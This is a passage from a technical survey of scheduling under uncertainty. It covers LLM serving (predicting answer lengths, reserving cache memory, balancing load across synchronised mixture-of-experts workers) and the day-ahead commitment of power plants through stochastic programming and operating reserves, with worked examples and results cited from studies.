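Li and colleagues compared this rule with a version of TRAIL given every exact length, using Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and a mixture of 70% reasoning requests and 30% requests from Microsoft Azure traces. Their rule lowered the 99th percentile of completion time by 35%, and they report reductions of up to 35–50% across workloads. It lowered the 95th percentile by only 1% and raised the mean by 19%. Users saw the first token 52% sooner on average, but then waited 25% longer between tokens.

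The evidence has some weaknesses. An appendix table repeats the same figures but lists order of arrival as the baseline, so it is unclear which comparison they describe. In another test, with 90% short requests and 10% long ones, the rules hardly differed. The 99th percentile for long requests was 200.5 seconds with the head start and 196.5 seconds with the least-remaining-work rule. The mathematical guarantee for this kind of head start requires light-tailed lengths and a single server. Li and colleagues acknowledge that coding requests break the first condition and batching breaks the second.

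### Reserving memory for an answer of unknown length

A scheduler must also decide how many requests to start. If it starts too many, their growing caches fill the memory, and it has to remove some of the requests. It can prevent this by reserving enough memory for the longest answer each request might produce, but most answers then leave much of that memory unused.

Chen, Ye and Zhou (2025), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Inference Optimization under Prediction Uncertainty*, give an example with five requests, each with a one-token prompt and a predicted answer length of one to four tokens. The memory holds ten tokens. A cautious scheduler reserves five tokens per request and runs two requests at a time. If every answer turns out to have one token, the requests finish after 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 steps, for a total of 9. A scheduler that knew the lengths would reserve two tokens per request and run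 all five at once, for a total of 5.

Chen and colleagues propose an alternative scheduler that initially estimates every answer at the shortest possible length and starts as many requests as would fit in memory at that length. When memory is about to run out, it removes requests with the lowest estimates first. If a request had generated 80 tokens before its removal, its answer must be at least 80 tokens long, so 80 becomes its new estimate. The scheduler discards the partial answer and later restarts the waiting requests in order of their estimates, lowest first, so short answers tend to finish early.

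The benchmark for both methods is a scheduler that knows every answer's length and runs the shortest answers first. Each method's ratio is its total completion time divided by the benchmark's, assuming that all requests are present at the start and that memory is very large. In the worst case, the cautious method's ratio grows at least as fast as (longest possible length / shortest possible length)^1.5, while the new method's grows only with the logarithm of the same quotient. When answers can have between 1 and 1,000 tokens and prompts take no memory, the worst-case ratio is more than 16,000 for the cautious method and about 2.9 for the new one.

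Real requests are less extreme. Chen and colleagues simulated up to 2,000 chatbot conversations on a model with 70 billion parameters. Even when the forecast for every request was only "between 1 and 1,000 tokens", the new method's average completion time was nearly the same as with perfect knowledge of the lengths.

Both the theory and the simulation assume that a restarted request produces the same answer. This holds if the model always chooses the most likely token. If it samples tokens randomly instead, a request that had reached 80 tokens might stop at 20 after a restart, so the revised estimate would no longer be a lower bound. A server could avoid the problem by keeping the partial text and continuing from it.

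### Whether to predict lengths at all

Yan and colleagues compared several predictors in October 2026, counting the time that the predictions take. Their method, LEAP, is based on the idea that if a model can determine when to stop, its internal state should contain signs of how long the answer will be. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) had also used this idea in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*. LEAP predicts the square root of the length from a weighted sum of the numbers that the model has computed by the end of the prompt. This needs 4,097 parameters, while the predictor from Zheng and colleagues has 185 million. LEAP also runs on an ordinary processor, leaving the graphics processor free to generate answers.

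All the predictors ranked the same chat requests for Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, under the same scheduling rule:

| Prediction method | Mean latency (milliseconds per token) | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None (order of arrival) | 251 | 360 |
| TRAIL | 107 | 189 |
| Zheng and colleagues, mean only | 78 | 152 |
| SSJF | 76 | 155 |
| LTR | 76 | 152 |
| LEAP | 64 | 127 |

The large advantage that Zheng and colleagues reported over SSJF and LTR did not appear in this test, which used a different model and a much lower request rate and left out the tail penalty. But the penalty accounted for little of the original gain, so the result casts doubt on how widely that gain applies. In simulations that excluded prediction overhead, their mean gave shorter average completion times than SSJF and slightly shorter ones than LTR, so the overhead of running a large predictor may cancel a small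 advantage in accuracy. Each figure in the table comes from a single run.

More accurate predictions did not always reduce delays. Repeating TRAIL's predictions during generation cut the average error from 245 to 167 tokens, but the extra computation made responses 13% slower. Updating LEAP's predictions during generation also made its responses 9% slower.

Li and colleagues argue that answer lengths are too random to predict well and that forecasts become unreliable when the mix of requests changes. Measurements by Wang and colleagues suggest that much of the variation in length is still predictable. For chat requests on one model, guessing the same length for every prompt missed a prompt's median by 265 tokens on average, while their best predictor missed it by 114. Individual answers differed from their own prompt's median by only 56 tokens. A change in the mix of requests is a more serious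 problem. When Yan and colleagues trained LEAP on chatbot conversations, mostly in English, and tested it on prompts in other languages, its rank correlation fell to 0.50. Learning from completed requests brought it back to 0.82.

The two sides also measure success differently. Prediction has clearly reduced average delays, but in simulations by Yan and colleagues with unfamiliar kinds of requests, LEAP and the mean from Zheng and colleagues produced higher 95th-percentile delays than serving requests in order of arrival. The head start improved the 99th-percentile delay but worsened the mean delay. Neither Li and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues tested the head start against LEAP or the tail penalty on the same requests. For now, providers have good reason to predict lengths if they want a low average delay, but little evidence that prediction will help them keep a promised limit on the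 99th percentile.

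## Processors that must wait for the slowest

The largest language models do not fit on one processor, so providers spread each model over many. In a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, each token uses only a few of the model's many specialised parts, called experts, which sit on different processors. The provider divides requests among workers, which are small groups of processors. Each worker holds the key-value caches of its own requests, but all the workers share the experts. According to *Data Parallel Deployment*, part of the manual for the serving program vLLM, the expert layers must synchronise across all workers every time the model runs, so a worker with no requests has to process dummy data to let the others continue.

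Each step therefore takes as long as its most heavily loaded worker. Suppose that at every step three workers take 50 milliseconds and a fourth takes 80, and that each worker is the slow one equally often. Each worker averages 57.5 milliseconds, but every step takes 80. A plan based on the average would overestimate the group's speed by about 40%.

vLLM's developers point out that long prompts make this worse, since one of them can hold up the whole group. Many providers read prompts on separate processors for this reason. Copies of a model that share no experts avoid the problem because they can run independently.

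### The expected maximum

If n workers have independent, normally distributed loads with the same mean and standard deviation, the largest load is on average roughly

expected maximum ≈ mean + standard deviation × √(2 ln n)

The chance that a load exceeds its mean by z standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). Setting this equal to 1/n, so that about one load in n should be higher, gives z = √(2 ln n). The true chance is smaller, so the formula overstates the maximum, and it does so noticeably even for a thousand workers:

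| Workers | Maximum above the mean (standard deviations) | By the formula | Average idle time if the coefficient of variation is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 24% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 39% |

With ten workers, the average step takes 1 + 0.2 × 1.54 = 1.31 times as long as the mean load requires. The average worker is therefore busy for 1/1.31, or 76%, of the time and idle for 24%. Adding workers leaves each one idle for more of the time, whereas pooling call-centre agents lets each one work closer to full capacity. This happens only when the workers' loads vary separately. If every load rises by the same amount at once, the step takes longer but nobody waits.

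As with a single queue, a slower but steadier method can be the better choice. Suppose one method takes 50 milliseconds a step on average, with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, and another always takes 60. The first is better for a worker running alone, but with ten synchronised workers it averages about 65 milliseconds a step, so the second is better.

Jeffrey Dean and Luiz André Barroso described the same problem for web services in *The Tail at Scale* (2013). In their example, a server usually answers in 10 milliseconds but takes more than a second once in a hundred times. If a user's request needs answers from 100 such servers, the chance that at least one is slow is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, so 63% of users wait more than a second. At one Google service, the 99th-percentile delay was 10 milliseconds when waiting for a single server and 140 milliseconds when waiting for all of them.

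"The Tail at Scale" describes sending a second copy of a late request to another server and using whichever answer comes first. In a Google test that read 1,000 items from 100 servers, sending the copy after 10 milliseconds cut the 99.9th-percentile time to read all the items from 1,800 milliseconds to 74 and added only 2% more requests. This works when the delay comes from a temporary problem at one server. It would not help a language-model worker that is slow because it has more cached text to read.

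### Why counting requests does not balance the work

Chen, Bu and colleagues (2026) report in *Load Balancing with Evolving Workloads in Large-Scale Language Model Serving* that waiting at synchronisation points took about 40% of execution time in Huawei's production systems. If loads were normal and independent, a group of 100 workers would lose that much time when the standard deviation of the loads was about 27% of their mean. Eliminating the waiting would raise output by two thirds.

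Common routers assign requests at random, in rotation, or to the worker with the fewest requests. Another method, the power of two choices, picks two workers at random and uses the one with fewer requests. None of these methods accounts for the length of a request. A worker reads all of its cached tokens at every step, so each step takes roughly a fixed time plus an amount proportional to the number of those tokens. A request with a 20,000-token prompt therefore slows the worker far more than one with a 500-token prompt, although each counts as one request.

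Suppose eight workers each have 64 requests. Prompts are equally likely to have 1,000 or 5,000 tokens, and each answer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending at any step. After the system has run for a while, a request holds about 4,000 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,240. Because the variances of independent requests add, a worker holds 256,000 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 17,900. Based on the figures for the expected maximum, the most heavily loaded worker holds about 25,500 tokens more than the average. If the fixed overhead is negligible, the average worker idles about 9% of the time, even though all eight have the same number of requests.

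Loads also change after the router has assigned the requests. Each active request adds one token per step, but this growth does not widen the gaps between workers while they all have the same number of requests. The gaps widen when requests finish. For example, when a request with a 5,000-token prompt ends after 1,000 tokens of output, its worker's load drops by 6,000 tokens at once. The router cannot easily rebalance the loads by moving another request, because it would have to copy that request's cache between processors, so it mainly relies on choosing which new requests fill the empty places.

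### Choosing requests that fill the gaps

Chen and colleagues measure imbalance as the total amount by which the workers fall short of the heaviest one:

imbalance = number of workers × largest load − total load

Suppose three workers hold 10,000, 8,000 and 6,000 tokens, so the imbalance is 0 + 2,000 + 4,000 = 6,000. The second and third have one free place each, and prompts of 4,000 and 2,000 tokens are waiting. If the router puts the longer prompt on the second worker and the shorter one on the third, the loads become 10,000, 12,000 and 8,000, and the imbalance is still 6,000. If it swaps them, all three workers hold 10,000 and the imbalance is zero.

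Chen and colleagues' exact policy makes this choice for all free places together. At each step it considers every way of filling as many places as possible from the queue, including ways that skip the oldest requests, and picks the one with the lowest imbalance. Adding a token to a worker below the current maximum reduces the imbalance by one. Adding a token that raises the maximum increases it by the number of workers minus one, or 15 with 16 workers, because all the others must wait longer.

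A short forecast lets the router account for upcoming departures. Suppose two workers hold 10,000 tokens each, and a request holding 4,000 of the first worker's tokens is about to finish. A new 3,000-token prompt should go to the first worker. Ignoring growth, the loads after the departure will then be 9,000 and 10,000, instead of 6,000 and 13,000 if it went to the second. The forecasting version of the policy adds up the predicted imbalance over the next H steps, giving later steps less weight. Chen and colleagues suggest a window of 50 to 80 steps, because loads further ahead will also depend on requests that have not yet arrived.

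The router must estimate which requests will finish within the window, and the mean remaining length is a poor guide. In the example with 64 requests per worker, every request has about 1,000 tokens left on average, so a plan based on the mean predicts that none will finish in the next 80 steps, when on average about five will.

Solving the exact problem at every step could take too long, so Bu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a faster approximation called BalanceRoute, described in *Tackling the Data-Parallel Load Balancing Bottleneck in LLM Serving*. While many places are free, it repeatedly picks the worker with the most free places and adds the waiting request that reduces imbalance most. When few places remain, it tries every combination of a handful of waiting requests for each worker. With four candidates, that is at most 16 combinations. The whole decision took a median of 1.2 milliseconds,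 compared with about 60 for a step of the model. The version without forecasts is called BR-0, and the version with them is called BR-H.

### What the theorem covers

Chen and colleagues' theorem covers the exact policy without forecasts. There are G workers with B places each. Prompt lengths are independent draws from a distribution with at least two possible values and a maximum of s tokens. Each answer ends with the same probability p at every step, regardless of its prompt, which rules out heavy-tailed answer lengths. Arrivals can be irregular, but their timing cannot depend on the lengths, and over time requests must arrive faster than a full system finishes them. If two prompt lengths are equally common, requests must arrive more than twice as fast as that. The queue therefore grows without limit, and the router always has plenty of requests to choose from.

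Under these assumptions, the long-run average imbalance satisfies

exact policy: imbalance ≤ (G − 1) × (s + ε) / p

fewest requests first: imbalance ≥ G × σ × √(B ln G) / 1,024

Here σ² is the variance of prompt length plus (1 − p)/p², and ε shrinks to zero as B grows, as long as G does not grow too quickly. The second bound also requires a large B. It holds for random assignment, rotation and the power of two choices too, if they take requests in order of arrival and never leave a place empty while requests wait. Once the system is full, all four policies give every worker exactly B requests and have the same long-run average imbalance.

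The second bound has the form of an expected maximum. Each worker's load is a sum of B independent amounts, so its standard deviation is σ√B, and the largest of G such loads exceeds the mean by an amount proportional to √(ln G). The exact policy avoids this growth because it uses new requests to correct old imbalances. At each step, completions remove on average a share p of the imbalance, while new requests and random completions add at most about (G − 1) × s. The two balance when the imbalance is (G − 1) × s / p, which does not depend on B. The ratio of the two bounds shows that the exact policy's advantage grows at least in proportion to √(B ln G).

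The theorem does not guarantee an improvement for systems of realistic size. In the example with eight workers, the upper bound on the exact policy's imbalance is at least 35 million tokens, while balancing the counts gives an imbalance of only about 200,000. The lower bound applies only when each worker has more than about 15 million requests. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose conservative constants and present the result as a rate of growth, not a forecast of the speed-up. They have not proved how close BalanceRoute comes to the exact policy, or that forecasts help. Under the theorem's assumptions, a request's age does not help predict when it will finish, so the router could not use a forecast based on age to identify which requests will leave first.

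### Tests on up to 144 processors

The tests measure BalanceRoute, not the exact policy. Bu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 on Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, near full capacity, with two sets of recorded requests. One was a company's private production record of 8,000 requests with a long tail of answer lengths. The other was 10,000 conversations from a public Microsoft Azure record. The main setup used 96 processors, of which 64 read prompts and 32 formed eight synchronised workers. Imbalance is in thousands of tokens and output in tokens per second:

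| Router | Imbalance, private record | Output | Imbalance, Azure | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 438 | 811 | 147 | 706 |
| Rotation | 255 | 847 | 110 | 771 |
| Power of two choices | 263 | 836 | 109 | 794 |
| Fewest requests | 215 | 843 | 105 | 785 |
| BR-0 (no forecasts) | 52 | 943 | 54 | 854 |
| BR-H, forecasts from all past answers | 41 | 979 | 44 | 893 |
| BR-H, forecasts from the same prompt | 36 | 977 | 38 | 909 |
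| BR-H, perfect forecasts | 24 | 1,029 | 35 | 957 |

BR-0 produced 11% more output than the best ordinary router on the private record and 8% more on Azure. It got most of its advantage by looking at current loads, without forecasting the mean or spread of answer lengths. Real forecasts raised the gains to between 12% and 16%, and perfect ones to about 21%. On the private record, either kind of real forecast also cut the 95th percentile of time per token to 79 milliseconds, from 83 under the best ordinary router.

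Better forecasts did not always produce more output. On the private record, forecasts based on the same prompt's history were much better than forecasts based on all past answers at predicting which requests would finish within 80 steps, but output was almost the same. The weight of the penalty for exceeding the maximum load mattered more. With perfect forecasts, doubling it from 48 to 96 cut output from 1,043 to 945 tokens per second, barely more than BR-0 produced with no forecasts.

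The Azure test provides little evidence about uncertain answer lengths. Bu and colleagues kept only answers longer than 1,000 tokens. These averaged 1,052 tokens, so most ended soon after the 1,000th. Differences in prompt length probably caused much of the imbalance.

They also varied the number of workers on the private record, keeping the request rate per worker constant. The largest setup had 144 processors, 64 of them in 16 synchronised workers. With 4, 8 and 16 workers, BR-0 beat the best ordinary router by 11%, 11% and 21%, and BR-H with perfect forecasts beat it by 13%, 22% and 35%. If loads were normally distributed, the total imbalance under ordinary routing should grow 2.8-fold from 4 to 8 workers and 2.5-fold from 8 to 16. The lowest measured imbalance among the ordinary routers grew 3.4-fold and 2.9-fold. Part of the change in output may have another cause, because the largest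 setup had twice as many workers as the middle one but only a quarter more processors for reading prompts.

Each result comes from a single run. The size of the imbalance is also uncertain, because Bu and colleagues define the figures as the gap between the most and least loaded workers, while Chen and colleagues define the same figures as the total shortfall. With eight workers, the total shortfall can be up to seven times the gap. This difference in definition does not affect the output figures.

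The ordinary routers may also be a weak comparison. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces DeepSeek's description of its own service, lists balanced cache use as a goal alongside equal request counts. Neither paper tests BalanceRoute against a router that aims for both.

The measurements cover only decoding, not the time a request spends waiting for a place. BR-0 often selects long prompts because they fill a large gap quickly, so newer requests could repeatedly overtake a short one. Chen and colleagues recommend adding limits on waiting time to the optimisation.

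## Committing power plants a day ahead

A router can correct an uneven load with its next few requests, but a grid operator must make some choices long before knowing how they will turn out. A large coal or gas plant can take hours to start, and once running it usually has to stay on for several more. Unit commitment is the task of deciding which plants will run in each hour of the next day.

Those plants must supply the net load, the demand left after wind and solar output. If net load is higher than expected, the operator can raise the output of running plants, start gas turbines and other fast plants, and as a last resort cut off some customers. If it is lower, the operator can reduce each plant's output only to its technical minimum, and may then have to waste wind power. These adjustments are all recourse, and many are expensive. Kiviluoma, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Impact of Wind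 Power on the Unit Commitment, Operating Reserves*, add that a commitment plan must also allow for imports, exports and idle plants held in reserve.

### The two-stage programme

A two-stage stochastic programme separates the decisions an operator makes before the uncertainty resolves from those that can wait until afterwards. For unit commitment, the operator chooses a schedule x to

minimise c(x) + Σ pₛ × Q(x, dₛ)

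Here x says which slow plants are on in each hour, and c(x) is the cost of starting them and keeping them running. Each scenario s is one possible course of net load over the day, dₛ, with probability pₛ. Q(x, dₛ) is the lowest cost of getting through that day with schedule x, and finding it takes a second optimisation:

Q(x, d) = minimum over y of (fuel + starts of fast plants + penalty × load cut)

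The second-stage choices, y, are the output of every plant, the starts of fast plants and any cuts to customers' load. In every hour, total output plus load cuts must equal net load. Each running plant must stay between its minimum and maximum output and can change its output only at a limited rate. The power flowing on each transmission line must also stay within the line's limit.

The operator can choose a different y in each scenario but must choose the same x for all of them, because the slow plants have to start before anyone knows which scenario will occur. Without that condition, the programme would give each scenario its own ideal schedule, as if the forecast were perfect.

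### What the mean-based plan costs

A mean-based plan uses the schedule x̄ that minimises c(x) + Q(x, average net load). Its true expected cost is the average over all scenarios with x̄ held fixed. John Birge's 1982 formula for the value of the stochastic solution, which was about 67 for the newspaper seller, subtracts the lowest achievable cost from this one:

value = [c(x̄) + Σ pₛ × Q(x̄, dₛ)] − [c(x*) + Σ pₛ × Q(x*, dₛ)]

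where x* is the schedule that solves the two-stage programme. The value cannot be negative, because x* has the lowest expected cost of all schedules, but it can be zero.

Suppose net load will be 80 or 120, with equal chances. Each unit of committed capacity costs 30 whether or not the operator needs it, and each unit of shortfall costs 100 or, in a second version, 50. The average costs are:

| Capacity committed | If a shortfall costs 100 | If a shortfall costs 50 |
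|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4,400 | 3,400 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 120 | 3,600 | 3,600 |

The mean-based plan commits 100 units in both versions and has a budgeted cost of 3,000, which includes no shortfall. When a shortfall costs 100, committing 120 is best and lowers the expected cost by 400, which is the value of the stochastic solution. An operator with a perfect forecast would pay 3,000 on average, 1,000 less than under the mean-based plan, so planning with scenarios achieves 400 of that possible saving.

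When a shortfall costs only 50, the best plan is to commit 80, less than the mean. As in the newsvendor problem, another unit is worth committing only if the chance of needing it exceeds its cost divided by the cost of a shortfall. That threshold is 30% in the first version and 60% in the second, and the chance of needing each unit between 80 and 120 is one half. If a shortfall cost 60, all three plans would cost 3,600, and knowing the spread would not reduce the cost.

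The value of accounting for variance can also disappear because power plants are indivisible. If the operator could commit only 80 or 120 and a shortfall cost 100, a plan for a net load of 100 would choose 120, which is already the best choice.

Cheap ways to adjust on the day therefore reduce both the cost of a bad forecast and the capacity worth committing in advance. Madaeni and Sioshansi found that letting customers' demand respond to conditions cut the cost of wind uncertainty significantly more than stochastic programming did.

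### Results on full power systems

Real operators do not commit plants for the average net load and hope for the best. They add reserves, meaning spare capacity that can produce power at short notice. In the toy case, a mean-based plan with a 20% reserve would commit 120 units and match the stochastic plan exactly. A study's result therefore depends heavily on the plan it uses for comparison:

| System | Rival plan | Did the rival carry reserves? | Saving from scenarios |
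|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, new plan every hour | Average forecast | Yes | About 0.25% |
| Ireland, new plan every 3 hours | Average forecast | Yes | About 0.9% |
| New England | Single forecast | Yes, 10% | 0.9–1.5% |
| Central western Europe | Single forecast | Yes | 0.9% |
| California | Ten wind scenarios plus plant failures | No set requirement | 5.4% |

The Irish figures come from Tuohy, Meibom and colleagues (2009), in *Unit Commitment for Systems With Significant Wind Penetration*. They simulated the year 2020 with 6,000 megawatts of wind power, enough to meet about 34% of demand. They compared two plans based on the same forecasts. One optimised over a branching set of scenarios, while the other used the average of those scenarios and carried extra reserves to cover forecast errors. Even perfect forecasts would have saved only 0.8% to 1.85%, so a better plan could save little.

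The plan that used the scenarios still imported more power from Great Britain, because a shortage of wind raised costs by more than a surplus lowered them. The plan also started plants less often and missed its reserve targets in fewer hours. Customers lost power in one hour of the year under each plan.

A saving of 0.25% is small enough for modelling choices to matter. An earlier version of the Irish model gave 0.6%, and the figure changed when Tuohy and colleagues let idle plants that can start within an hour count as reserve. Their solver also stopped once it was within 1% of the optimum, a tolerance four times as large as the saving. When they checked one week with a tighter tolerance, its total cost changed by only 0.02%, which is reassuring, but one week is a small part of the year.

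In *Stochastic Unit Commitment at Scale*, Watson and Woodruff combined actual 2011 demand in New England with simulated wind. They compared a deterministic plan that held 10% reserves with a scenario plan that used 50 wind scenarios a day and held 2%. The deterministic plan cost more in every quarter and fell short of its reserve margin on about a tenth of days. It had to cut load five times over the year, compared with once for the scenario plan.

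Watson and Woodruff estimate the saving at $64.5 million a year. They regard that as a lower bound, partly because natural gas was cheap in 2011, so "it now costs very little to be wrong", and partly because their simulated forecasts followed the actual wind suspiciously well, which favours the deterministic plan. The dollar figure is less reliable than the percentages. More than half of it comes from the summer quarter, when the monthly savings imply operating costs five or six times as high as in the other quarters.

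*Solving stochastic unit commitment in a high performance computing environment* (Papavasiliou and Aravena, 2016) models seven countries in central western Europe with 656 generators. Planning with scenarios reduced the expected cost from €28.76 million to €28.49 million a day, saving about €96 million a year. In the same model, Europe's zonal market, which ignores congestion inside each zone when it schedules plants, adds between €295 million and €631 million a year to costs. Better market design would therefore save several times as much as better treatment of uncertainty.

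The Californian result is much larger, but it does not measure the value of the stochastic solution, because the stochastic plan was not compared with a mean-based one. *A Comparative Study of Stochastic Unit Commitment and Security-Constrained Unit Commitment* (Papavasiliou and Oren, 2013) used a model with 130 generators and enough wind to meet the state's targets for 2030. It compared the stochastic plan with one that had to avoid cutting load in ten wind scenarios, even if either of two nuclear units failed. That plan also fixed the schedule of fast plants a day ahead to keep the calculation manageable.

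The rival plan therefore committed far too much capacity. Keeping plants running at their minimum output cost $1.21 million a day, against $0.70 million under the scenario plan, which could wait to commit its fast plants. Over 1,000 simulated days, the scenario plan cost an average of $5.64 million a day and the rival plan $5.96 million. Much of the 5.4% saving probably comes from using recourse well, and the scenario plan achieved it by committing less capacity than the rival.

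Other work on California compared planning with scenarios to holding ordinary reserves. *Reserve Requirements for Wind Power Integration* (Papavasiliou, Oren and O'Neill, 2011) found that scenarios did better than common reserve rules on a model with 122 generators. A later progress report, *Renewable Energy Integration* (Oren, Callaway and colleagues, 2013), estimated that scenarios captured nearly half of the gain from perfect forecasts.

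### Tuning the reserves instead

The operations researcher Warren Powell has argued that a deterministic plan with well-tuned reserves can match or outperform a stochastic programme. An analyst keeps the ordinary scheduling model, adds adjustable settings such as the size of the reserve, and simulates many realistic days to find the settings with the lowest average cost. The resulting policy is variance-aware because the spread of forecast errors determines the best settings, but the daily optimisation still uses a single forecast.

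Powell's argument also points to a weakness in the two-stage programme. In the programme, the operator learns the whole day's net load as soon as the slow plants are committed, and can prepare at dawn for a drop in wind that nobody could foresee until the afternoon. Real operators learn the net load hour by hour, so the programme tends to underestimate the cost of corrections. A simulator can withhold information until the operator would actually have it, so the analyst can tune the reserves under more realistic conditions.

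How well tuning works depends on whether the reserve can change from day to day. Suppose half of all days are windy, with a net load of 80 or 120, and half are calm, with a net load of 95 or 105. Capacity costs 30 and a shortfall 100, as before:

| Plan | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Mean, no reserve | 3,625 |
| Mean plus the best fixed reserve (5 units) | 3,525 |
| Mean plus 5 units on calm days and 20 on windy days | 3,375 |
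| Scenarios | 3,375 |

The best fixed reserve saves 100 of the 250 that planning with scenarios saves, and a reserve that varies with the forecast's spread saves all 250. *Weather-Driven Flexibility Reserve Procurement* (2022) applies this idea to New York, which planned for 9,000 megawatts of offshore wind. It calculates the reserve requirement from weather statistics.

A more flexible version replaces the fixed requirement with a demand curve, which sets how much the operator will pay for each additional unit of reserve. The US Department of Energy's *New Approach to Determine the Need for Operating Reserves in Electricity Markets* describes such a curve from Argonne National Laboratory. The curve combines the cost of unserved energy with the expected loss of load, given possible plant failures and errors in the demand and wind forecasts. Several US operators already used simpler curves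 that ignored forecast errors, so this approach would fit their markets more easily than stochastic scheduling would. California's imbalance reserves have a similar purpose.

Stochastic scheduling fits markets badly partly because of prices. *Accounting for Uncertainty via Operating Reserve Demand Curves* (Mays) gives a small example in which the best schedule leaves a 10% chance of a reserve shortage. The price of power is $1,000 per megawatt-hour if the shortage happens and $50 otherwise, which averages $145. The most expensive committed plant loses money on nine days in ten and depends on the rare high price to cover its costs. Its owner has to trust the operator's probabilities and its willingness to let prices rise that far.

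Advocates of scenarios reply that simple reserves become inadequate as wind power grows. *Towards a Sustainable Power Grid* (2021) warns that deterministic plans based on single forecasts will create immense reliability problems. Watson and Woodruff tested a similar claim by raising wind's share of New England's supply in October 2011 from 26% to 43%. The scenario plan cost 7.6% more than the deterministic one, but it left about 7,000 megawatt-hours of demand unmet, compared with 73,000 under the deterministic plan.

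Papavasiliou and Oren value lost load at $5,000 per megawatt-hour, which would make the difference worth about $330 million. The extra operating cost was probably closer to $15 million, judging by Watson and Woodruff's figures for that quarter. Much of the unmet demand might not lead to blackouts, because a real operator would look for emergency supplies that the simulation leaves out.

Watson and Woodruff then raised the deterministic plan's reserve setting from 5% to 20%. Unmet demand fell to 35,000 megawatt-hours, still five times as much as under the scenario plan. The deterministic plan's cost rose by about 10%, so the scenario plan was now 1.8% cheaper as well as more reliable. This is good evidence against simply adding reserves, but weaker evidence against Powell's proposal, because they tried a higher setting rather than searching for the best reserve rule in a simulator.

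Scenarios can also account for where reserves are located. Spare capacity cannot help a city if the lines into it are full. A single reserve requirement for the whole grid ignores this, and setting separate requirements for each area gives the analyst many more settings to tune. A stochastic programme checks in each scenario whether the power can reach its customers. Papavasiliou and Oren (2013), in *Multiarea Stochastic Unit Commitment for High Wind Penetration*, found that ignoring transmission limits and equipment failures can cause significant errors in estimates of the economic effects of renewable power.

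### The computing burden

A stochastic programme repeats the second-stage problem for every scenario, so its size grows roughly in proportion to the number of scenarios. In Papavasiliou and Aravena's European model, a deterministic plan has about 570,000 variables, including 9,552 whole-number choices such as on or off. A stochastic plan with 120 scenarios has 53 million variables, including 1.15 million whole-number choices.

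Solvers usually split the problem by scenario. The solver first finds a separate schedule for the slow plants in each scenario, then adds penalties that push the schedules towards agreement. Separate processors can work on the scenarios at the same time, but some scenarios took up to 75 times as long as others. To keep the remaining processors from waiting, Papavasiliou and Aravena let each one continue with the latest results available. With 60 scenarios, ten nodes took 1.5 hours on average and 4.7 hours at worst. A deterministic plan with three kinds of reserve took 13.6 hours on one node, so the total computing was similar.

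Watson and Woodruff solved their New England model with 100 scenarios in 10 minutes on average. They argue that an operator would need only an ordinary cluster of computers, and that there is little evidence that a good plan requires hundreds of thousands of scenarios.

Recent methods try to use far fewer scenarios. *Scenario Reduction for the Two-Stage Stochastic Unit Commitment Problem* (Werner, Morales and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of choosing a small set to stand in for a large one. The best single scenario is the one whose ideal schedule has the lowest average cost across the full set, and the paper proves that one of the methods always picks it first. In the toy case with a shortfall cost of 100, that scenario is a net load of 120. Planning for it alone gives the best schedule, unlike planning for the mean.

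On a test grid with 24 nodes, plans made with about five well-chosen scenarios often came within around 2% of the cost of plans made with 200. Using so few scenarios greatly reduces computing, but 2% is more than scenarios saved over reserves in Ireland, New England or central western Europe. Although the systems differ, an operator who used such an approximation could lose the savings that justified using scenarios.

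Other methods train a neural network to estimate the second-stage cost. In *Neural Two-Stage Stochastic Optimization for Solving Unit Commitment Problem*, Shao, Qin and Yu (2025) compress the scenarios into a short list of numbers. The network predicts the expected cost of corrections from this list and a proposed schedule. Because the network consists of linear pieces, it can be added to the first-stage problem and handled by an ordinary solver. The size of that problem then no longer depends on the number of scenarios. On grids of up to 118 nodes, the method was usually more than 100 times as fast as conventional solvers and came within 1% of the optimum. The tests left out fast plants that the operator can start in the second stage.

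Fusco, Lodi and Marla (2026), in *Learning to Solve Two-Stage Stochastic Unit Commitment Problems with Quality Guarantees*, include those plants and remove the remaining error. Their network also proposes a schedule, but the solver calculates that schedule's true cost in every scenario and uses the result to correct the estimate. The method repeats these steps until it proves that no schedule is better, which took 1 to 13 rounds. With fast plants included, it was up to 214 times as fast as solving the full problem directly.

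The proof covers only the 10, 50 or 100 scenarios in the problem, so the schedule may still be poor if those scenarios represent the weather badly. The largest test grid had 118 nodes, while Papavasiliou and Aravena list a model of PJM, a large US grid operator, with 13,867. The benchmark for these learning methods is the full scenario problem, so the speed-ups do not measure how much an operator would save compared with well-tuned reserves.

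### Committing in stages

An operator can also leave some decisions until later than a day ahead. In *Smart Operation of Smart Grid* (2011), Pravin Varaiya, Felix Wu and Janusz Bialek proposed risk-limiting dispatch, in which the operator buys capacity in several steps as the forecast improves. At each step, the operator accounts for the option to buy more later, usually at a higher price. By the last step, the operator must have enough capacity to keep the risk of a shortage below a chosen limit.

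Suppose the expected net load is 100 units, the forecast error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the operator accepts a 5% risk of shortage. If the operator must buy everything a day ahead at 30 a unit, it needs 116.4 units, which cost about 3,490.

Suppose the operator can also buy capacity an hour ahead for 45, when the standard deviation of the remaining error has fallen to 6. To keep the risk of shortage at 5%, the operator then needs 9.9 units more than the updated forecast. A unit is worth buying a day ahead only if the chance of needing it an hour ahead is at least 30/45, or two-thirds. The operator therefore buys 106.4 units a day ahead and an average of 5.2 more an hour ahead. The expected cost falls to about 3,430, and the risk of shortage never exceeds 5%.

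As with on-call agents in a call centre, most of the safety margin moves from the first decision to the later one. But buying in stages does not help with a plant that needs twelve hours to start, because the day-ahead decision is the last one the operator can make about it.

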